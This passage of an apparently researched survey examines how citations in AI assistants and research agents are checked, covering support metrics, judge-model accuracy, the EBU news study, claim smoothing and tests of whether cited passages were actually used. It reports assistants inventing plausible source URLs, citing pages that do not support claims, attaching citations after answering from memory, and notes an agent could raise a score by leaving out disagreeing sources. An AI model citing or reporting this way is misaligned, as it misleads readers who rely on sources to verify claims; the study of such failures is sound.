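Splitting the third sentence into two claims, one about the four years and one about the cost, raises recall to 3/5 = 0.6 and precision to 5/7 = 0.71, even though the answer is unchanged. Smaller claims allow partial credit and make it easier to see what went wrong. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents, has its judge model split each claim into factual propositions and check each one using only the supplied sources. With the same prompt, the judge can assess sources one at a time or jointly, so two pages can together support a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million.

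TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, gives partial credit differently. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) give a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. To save money, their judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence. Our answer would get 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points for its first three sentences, for a weighted precision of 2/3 and a weighted recall of 2/4. The totals match ALCE's by coincidence, since the third sentence would gain half a point and the second would lose half because the judges would not read passage 3.

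Anyone checking citations also has to decide how to treat sentences that have none. Gao and colleagues expect a citation for every sentence because almost everything the models wrote was informative, apart from remarks such as "I'm happy to help". A stricter audit would also check whether the uncited sentences are true. The benchmark ReportBench does this by checking uncited statements against the web, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research.

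On the web, matching a sentence to its source takes some guesswork. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) extracts citations from finished reports with a parser, a program that follows the formatting of the text. The parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. That suits writers who put one reference at the end of a paragraph. But if the ferry sentence came first in our answer, the parser would check it against passages about opening dates and record a failure, whereas ALCE would record a missing citation.

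### Classifiers, judge models and people

Gao and colleagues implemented $\phi$ with TRUE, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, trained to decide whether one text implies another. It agreed with human labels on 85.1 percent of recall judgments and 77.6 percent of precision judgments. The lower figure for precision is unsurprising, because a single precision judgment can depend on three calls to the classifier, any of which may be wrong.

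Most newer checks use a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Thakur and colleagues compared one such model, GPT-4o, with trained human judges on answers from 45 systems. The judges assessed 6,742 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its first cited passage, without seeing GPT-4o's judgments.

| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
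| No support | 35% | 18% |

They gave the same label to 56 percent of the pairs. Some agreement comes from luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

Here $a$ is how often the two sides agreed, and $b$ is how often they would have agreed if each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. The proportions in the table give $b = 0.34$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.33, which is modest agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

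On another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and their agreement with it rose to 72 percent. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because people tend to accept a suggestion unless it is clearly wrong.

The human labels have problems too. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. On the pairs judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original human judge 31 percent of the time. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a fact in the middle of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence about two people both being 19, although the passage gave both ages. At other times they seemed to accept a claim because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o typically missed errors at the end of a sentence or labeled passages as partial support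 when they only shared the sentence's theme. Because only one person did the re-check, it can't establish whether GPT-4o or the human judges are better overall, but it does show that a single human label can't be treated as the truth.

Judge models are more useful for comparing systems than for judging a particular citation. GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 systems in much the same order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. A judge model's average score can also be close to the human average even when the two disagree on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, and scores how well the retrieved text supports each answer on a scale from 0 to 2. The human average was 1.632 and the GPT-5.4 judge's average was 1.667, but kappa was only 0.40.

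### How good a judge model has to be

A developer who plans to check millions of citations will want the cheapest judge that is accurate enough. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) compared eight judges.

They started with overviews of 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and combined them into one long report with sources. They then altered about 60 percent of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or replacing the source with a page on another topic. One altered claim describes the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum. It cites a textbook page that defines the series as an infinite sum, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

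The report yielded 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. Six language models labeled each pair for relevance and for factual support, making 1,248 decisions in total, and agreed unanimously on 870. A human reviewer examined every decision and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3 percent of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4 percent supported the claim. That is well below the roughly 40 percent of claims left unaltered, so many citations must have failed to support even the original claims.

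The table gives each judge's F1 against these labels. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. Cost is relative to the cheapest model, at June 2026 prices.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support | Kappa, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
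| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

The confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap on factual support, so paying 49 times as much brought no clear improvement. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance and cost about twice as much as the cheapest judge. The relevance results vary partly because the instructions asked whether the source provided "supporting information", which made relevance harder to distinguish from factual support.

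The two leaders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six models that produced the labels, which may have inflated their scores. Leung and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their results, and GPT-5-mini did keep its lead in relevance on the cases that the human settled. But Opus lost its lead in support on those cases, with an F1 of 0.672 against 0.780 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Similar F1 scores can hide opposite faults. About 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. From the published F1 scores and the rates at which judges rejected good citations, we can work out roughly what two of them did:

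| Judge | Good citations accepted | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 54 | 12 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the main failure in judging support is rejecting good citations. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more than three times as many citations as it wrongly rejected. Which mistake matters more depends on how the judge is used. A judge can be strict if it flags citations for a human editor, but it shouldn't be lenient if it approves them without review.

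These results all come from a single document full of planted errors, and ordinary reports contain fewer and subtler ones. A team choosing a judge would do better to label a few hundred citations from its own system, preferably with two people per citation, and count both kinds of mistake each judge makes.

### What journalists found in four assistants

People carried out every step of the largest check of deployed products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it, and the BBC led it. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and the organizers didn't choose them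 to provoke mistakes.

The 271 journalists who reviewed the answers didn't know which assistant had written them. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact and opinion, editorializing, and context. For sourcing, they judged whether the assistant's sources supported its claims. They chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". Each broadcaster's project team then checked that the evidence backed every significant issue.

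At least one significant issue of some kind turned up in 45 percent of answers, and 31 percent had a significant sourcing issue.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Significant sourcing issues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 483 | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 160 | 24% |
| Copilot | 675 | 104 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 101 | 15% |
| All four | 2,709 | 848 | 31% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the share falls to 18 percent, so the headline figure doesn't represent any of the four products well. Only 42 percent of all answers had no sourcing issue of any size.

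The category is broader than citation support because it includes answers with no direct link, a problem found mostly in Gemini. But in many cases, the cited page did not support the claim. Perplexity wrote that the German news program Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited Tagesschau page does not describe it that way. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Other links led nowhere because the assistant had made up a plausible address on the broadcaster's own site.

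These are percentages of answers, and an answer with more citations has more chances to fail. If each citation independently had a 96 percent chance of being sound, about a third of answers with ten citations would still contain a bad one. ChatGPT's citations could therefore have a fairly low failure rate even though 24 percent of its answers failed.

Two features of the study's design may have made the results worse than they would be in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would add this, and it may have pushed the assistants toward sources that fitted poorly. The reviewers also worked for organizations that want more control over how AI companies use their content, although hiding the assistants' names limits the effect of that. Another feature may have made the results better, because the questions were weeks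 old when they were asked, and the EBU notes that assistants do worse on fast-moving stories.

The free versions were also weaker than the paid ones, and developers have since replaced them. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time. Some evidence suggests that the assistants were improving even before that change. The BBC ran a smaller version of the study in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of answers in its data with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. The share with significant sourcing issues stayed at about 47 percent for Gemini and fell to between 10 and 15 percent for the other three assistants. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so the real improvement in those products may have been larger.

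The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on an EBU event and still quoted the 2025 figures. The closest thing to a successor comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable but that the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Its questions and scoring differ too much from the EBU's for the two studies to show a trend.

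### Working links and unsupported claims

Research agents write longer reports with far more citations, which makes human review expensive. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC used an automatic pipeline to test 14 models. They ran each model in the same kind of research agent, with web search and citation instructions, then extracted the citations with their parser and fetched the cited pages.

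Every citation went through three checks. The first tested whether the link opened. In the second, a judge model decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim. In the third, called Fact Check, a judge compared the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page. A citation failed Fact Check if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain.

For the 11 frontier models (the strongest commercial ones), 94 to 100 percent of links worked and 81 to 96 percent of pages were relevant. The share of cited claims that passed Fact Check was lower, ranging from 38.9 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, with a median of 54 percent. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7 percent of its pages were relevant, but only 47.7 percent of its cited claims passed Fact Check. A reader who checked only that its links opened to pages on the right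 topic would miss most of its failures to support a claim.

Three other models, all with openly available weights, produced a usable cited report for only 17 to 40 percent of queries.

Onweller and colleagues call the third measure "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true statement fails if the page doesn't contain it. Treating uncertain cases as failures is reasonable for a reader who wants to verify a claim, though it lowers the score by an unknown amount. The score also falls, again by an unknown amount, when the parser applies a citation to earlier sentences it wasn't meant to cover.

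Long pages may also cause false failures. The paper says the relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words, but doesn't say whether the same limit applied to Fact Check. If it did, a claim backed only by the last paragraph of a long article would have failed.

An overly strict judge can't explain everything, however. Let $\pi$ be the true share of citations that support their claims, $f$ the share of bad citations that the judge accepts, and $g$ the share of good ones that it rejects. The share it passes is

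$$m = \pi(1-g) + (1-\pi)f, \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = \frac{m - f}{1 - f - g}.$$

Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it but don't report $f$ or $g$. Their results still limit how strict the judge could have been. If it never accepted a bad citation and all of Claude Opus 4.5's citations were good, it must have rejected 23.2 percent of good citations. At that rate, the true share of good citations would be 47.7 / 76.8 = 62 percent for GPT-5.4 and 51 percent for GPT-5 Mini. If the judge treats every model's citations alike, these are the highest possible figures, and more than a third of GPT-5.4's cited claims lacked support. Truncation could break that assumption if some models cite longer pages than others.

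The paper gives a sample size of 130 queries, but its success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 percent, fit 30 queries per model, or a multiple of 30. If there were only 30, small differences between models would mean little.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search, from 2 to 150 tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search). The table gives the share of cited claims that passed Fact Check.

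| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. The paper summarizes the decline as "approximately 42%", which is the average of a 62-percentage-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6.

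Their explanation is information overload, in which a model that reads more pages mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent with more searches may also write a longer report and make more specific claims, which are harder to support. A fair test would vary only the number of pages read, keeping the report's length and number of claims fixed. The steepest drops are also the least certain, since a report based on two calls probably has few citations to count, and GPT-5.4's fall from 37.2 to 16.7 percent happens in a single step after a long plateau. Claude Opus 4.6's steady decline is better evidence that the problem is real. A separate question is where in the process an agent loses track of its sources, which developers can address without retraining the model.

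### Newer models and stronger conclusions

By the autumn of 2026, several of these models had successors. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested some of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They looked for smoothing, their term for when a report draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its sources allow. A sentence-by-sentence check can miss this fault.

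In their example, a report concludes that predicting images piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, looks more promising than the method behind Stable Diffusion. The report cites a paper on Emu3, a model that generates images this way, and people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower on an automatic benchmark. A judge who finds the favorable result will probably pass the citation.

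SmoothScore, the method used by Singha Roy and colleagues, first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. The software groups the findings by topic, and a judge model rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as material and 4 or more as severe. These are the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of their four question sets, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system.

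| System | Material or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and Gemini Deep Research is a finished commercial product. The GPT and Claude models used web search.

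These numbers cover only conclusions, which are the hardest claims to support, so they should not be read as a continuation of the Fact Check results. An agent told to find counterevidence will also usually find some, and a judge model then decides how much it matters. The ranking, with GPT-5.6 well ahead and Gemini far behind, held on all four question sets and is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Severe cases were rare for the four GPT and Claude models.

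SmoothScore also searches only the documents a report cites, so the one-sided bridge answer, which gives 1931 "without doubt" and never mentions the travel blog, would pass. An agent could improve its score by leaving out sources that disagree with it, so a check for one-sidedness should include everything the agent retrieved. These checks also don't establish whether a source deserves trust. The EBU's reviewers found assistants citing satire, an eBay listing and Kremlin web pages for factual claims, and *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that no current benchmark covers every step from the claim to the reliability of its source.

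Singha Roy and colleagues also recorded which pages the agents had opened. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two best systems in their tests, had opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. It may have relied on the extracts shown in search results. A page can support a claim even if the model hasn't read it.

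## Checking that the model used the source it cites

A support check will rarely catch post-rationalization, because a passage picked to agree with a finished sentence will nearly always support it. To find out where a claim came from, someone has to change the passages given to the model, run the model again, and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

### When the origin of a claim matters

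Readers who only want to verify the bridge's opening year can ignore where the model got it, unless the passages disagree. If the model learned the wrong year, 1932, in training, it may cite the travel blog because the blog gives the same year. A reader who opens the blog will find 1932 there, but won't learn that a better source gives a different year. Where an answer came from also matters to whoever maintains the documents. If a company corrects its refund policy but its chatbot has been answering from what it learned in training, the chatbot will keep giving the old policy, even though every citation looked sound before the correction.

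In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues argue that users should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. That works only if the answer came from those sources. They suggest that a model answering from memory should cite nothing or name "model memory" as its source. A system that did so would lose points on ALCE's citation recall, which counts every uncited sentence as a failure.

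### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage both supports the claim and affected it. No single test establishes that effect, so they give two requirements for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant passages, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

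Their experiment tests the requirement about irrelevant passages. For each question from Natural Questions, they gave five Wikipedia passages to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases, typically four tokens long, and can give one phrase several citations. The researchers copied a cited phrase to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, ran the model again, and checked whether it now cited that passage for the phrase.

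One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When the model answered again, it cited the Nixon text as well as passages 1 and 2.

| Where they planted the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the planted passage for it |
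|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out cases in which the phrase did not reappear. To check that the planted passages didn't contain the claim, the researchers took the cases in which the model had cited a planted passage and gave the model only that passage. It produced the original phrase in 14 to 21 percent of these cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when given passages it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a much wider gap. The planted words sometimes work as a hint, and the model's answers vary a good deal with any change of input.

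The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited in an experiment designed to attract such citations, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. In the *Rocky* case, the original citations stayed in place and may well have been faithful. The result shows that a few matching words can easily lead a model to cite a passage.

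### Subtracting what happens without planting

A planted passage might have received a citation anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control for this. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered from five passages. It had to end every sentence with exactly one citation and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

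From each cited sentence, a program took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The model then answered again. The program found the new sentence most similar to the original one and recorded whether it cited the altered passage. (The two sentences had to share at least 30 percent of their distinct words.)

When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

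The effect of planting is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

In the control, the model gets the same passages without the four words. For a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited, the control rate must be zero, because removing the four words restores the original input. The model always chooses the most probable next token, so it writes its original answer again. For a passage taken from another question, the researchers had to run the control. The model and three other models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

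The control matters most for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. Suppose the bridge answer reads "It opened in 1931 [1]. It took four years to build [2]." Someone plants words from the first sentence in passage 2, then counts any citation of passage 2 in the new answer. The new answer will probably cite passage 2 anyway, because the second sentence already did. Khan and Bhuyan counted this way and got rates that make post-rationalization look very common.

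| Dataset | Cited anywhere, after planting | Cited anywhere, without planting | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

The control rate is 100 percent because the researchers selected only passages that the answer already cited. The rate can therefore only fall, which happens whenever the altered input leads the model to drop a citation. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points. The 55 percent that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages doesn't have this flaw, because they also counted citations for the phrase itself.

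### Three search agents and their base model

Khan and Bhuyan then tested whether training for correct answers changes how a model cites. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three models trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three got rewards for correct final answers during training, and R-Search also got rewards for steps in its search. All four models received the same instructions and the same five passages for about 500 questions from each dataset.

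The table gives the effect of planting in a retrieved but uncited passage, with each agent's difference from the base model in brackets.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% (−1.2) | 14.1% (+0.1) | 14.7% (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% (+4.3) | 7.5% (−1.6) | 12.2% (+3.1) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% (−0.9) | 13.6% (−1.2) | 18.6% (+3.8) |
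| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% (+1.3) | 3.6% (+0.8) | 5.9% (+3.0) |

No agent was reliably better than the base model on any dataset. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points worse (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search was also worse on the other three datasets, but the evidence for this is weak. When the researchers instead planted words in passages from other questions, or counted citations anywhere in the answer, none of R-Search's differences was significant.

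Every model's rate is much lower on RAGTruth. This could be because its passages come from the web instead of Wikipedia or because its answers are longer, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model's rate depends on the dataset.

The samples gave the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit that a developer would care about. A 7-point improvement would halve the base model's rate on Natural Questions, and it is impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate is only 2.9 percent. On HAGRID, the intervals for Search-R1 and ReSearch both include improvements of up to 4.9 points, a third of the base rate. However, eight of the twelve differences were for the worse.

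The lack of improvement is unsurprising. The grounding-gap identity implies that a correctness reward favors careful citing only if careful citing goes along with right answers, and Search-R1 wrote no citations in training. The comparison therefore tests whether learning to search and answer well makes a model cite more carefully as a side effect. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test as a penalty in training, which would target careful citing directly.

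### How much the comparison can bear

Giving every model the same passages separates citing from searching, but the agents had learned to search again when their results fell short, and here they couldn't. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42 percent of the Natural Questions and 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30 and 37 percent for the base model. It also broke the citation format more often, and the researchers discarded those answers. If the questions it skipped were the hardest to cite correctly, its rates look better than they would if it had answered every question. An agent might also cite more faithfully when it has chosen the passages itself.

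The study did not include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. This matters little for Search-R1 and ReSearch, unless a benefit from one part of training cancelled a harm from another. It matters more for R-Search, because its higher rate could come from fine-tuning on search data rather than from its reward.

All four models are also based on one small model from 2024, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The experiment needs only a model's text output, so anyone could repeat it on a current commercial system.

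A harder objection is that when a citation moves to passage 4 after the words are planted there, the model could be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this reading fits. It is most plausible when the four words contain the whole fact, such as "opened in June 1931" in a passage about our bridge. It is much less plausible for the Joker, where "Heath Ledger plays the" is a broken-off phrase after a cartoon plot. The model had a better source available, so citing this passage was a bad choice even if the model was following the instruction.

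But citing the wrong passage doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then attached the wrong citation number. The experiment tests whether citations follow surface wording, and post-rationalization is one possible explanation when they do.

Some evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, each once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", this preference depended heavily on whether the question named something that was also in the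 document, here Uganda. Changing the activations at that word in the question could restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that had the largest effects.

This fits a model that cites by matching names. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied one small model with one document at a time.

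### Removing a passage

Planting shows what attracts a citation. Another experiment tests what the answer depends on, by removing a passage and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the effect of removing a set of sources $S$ as

$$\text{drop}(S) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus S, Q),$$

where $R$ is the answer the model originally gave, $Q$ is the question and $C$ is everything it had to read. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software feeds it the old one and reads off the probability of each token. To test a single claim, it uses only the tokens of that claim.

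Here are some invented numbers for the bridge question:

| Passage removed | Probability of "1931" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| 1, city archive | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2, travel blog | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3, other bridge | 0.90 | 0 |

The drop for the archive is ln(0.90 / 0.30) = 1.10, so the answer depended heavily on it. Removing the blog makes 1931 slightly more likely, because the blog supported 1932. A citation to passage 1 passes this test, and one to passage 3 fails.

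Removing sources one at a time takes one run of the model per source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat each sentence as a source, and their Natural Questions articles average 103 sentences. ContextCite therefore removes a random half of the sentences, on average, and repeats this 32 times. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero, which is suitable because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 removals were enough to match or beat simpler methods, such as checking which words the model attended to.

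Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same 32 can be used to check every claim in the answer. This is practical for an audit or for a legal opinion that someone will act on, but not for every query to a busy search engine. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources before the main model tests the rest can reduce the computation, with some loss of accuracy.

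Removing one passage at a time can seriously understate the importance of duplicate evidence. If we add passage 4, the newspaper report that also gives 1931, the probability of "1931" might be 0.95 with the archive, the newspaper report or both, and 0.30 with neither. Removing only one of them leaves the probability at 0.95, so both get a score of zero even though the answer depends on having at least one. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes the same weakness in generative search.

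ContextCite does better here because it sometimes removes both passages. The left-hand side of its equation is 2.94 when either passage is present and −0.85 when neither is, a gap of 3.79. The fitted weights split this gap, so each passage gets about 1.9 (ignoring the shrinkage from Lasso). But if five passages gave the year, each would get a sixteenth of the gap, and one in 32 random removals would eliminate all five. Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over every combination of the others, would give each a fifth. Computing them exactly for 20 sources takes about a million combinations.

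A claim can also stay probable without any source if it follows from an earlier sentence in the answer. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can infer the second sentence from the first. Removing a sentence can also change what its neighbors mean, for instance by making a later "he" refer to someone else.

If the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, removing every passage may barely lower the probability of that answer. A low score for the archive is then arguably right, since the answer didn't need it. But a developer who sees only the low score can't tell whether the date was available from training or from another passage.

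The method is most useful when combined with a support check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that most influenced its answer and asked whether they supported it. This detected wrong answers better than giving the model all the sentences again. If the archive most influenced an answer of "1932" but doesn't support that date, the model has probably misread it.

### Changing the fact

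Wallat and colleagues left one requirement untested, which concerns altering the information in a cited passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a more direct experiment based on this requirement. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. If the model then gives the false number, it used the passages; if it repeats the original, it answered from memory. They tested six models on 800 questions each.

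| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for answers from memory as for answers taken from the passages. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave 1866.

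The rates depend on how far the new year is from the true one. The default edit moved the year by 18 to 40 years. Moving it by only two to five years lowered the rate from 8.2 to 4.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3 to 8.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. The smaller figures are probably more accurate, because a model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and correctly judged it wrong. The editing also has to be thorough. Abbas and colleagues first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

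They used these results to test how well removing passages identifies answers that came from memory. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. After a removal, the model can still answer from memory or another passage, whereas changing a fact forces it to choose between the changed fact and those other sources.

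Support checks also scored near 0.5, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to models choosing citations that agree with what they wrote. That explanation works well for ordinary passages but not for this experiment, because none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for a remembered value still contained it. A competent support check should have rejected those citations, but the small entailment classifiers in the test missed the contradiction.

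A model may also know a fact without using that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. This makes it hard to classify an ordinary answer. When memory and the archive both give 1931, either could have been enough to produce the answer. An experiment that changes the archive shows what the model would do if the two conflicted, but in the original question they agreed.

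### Agents that choose what to read

The same methods work on agents that do their own searching. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) studied an agent that explores a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. They used 25 questions that the underlying model, Mistral-Small-4, could not answer without retrieval. The agent typically visited about twelve entities per question and cited two.

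| Change to the graph | Correct answers |
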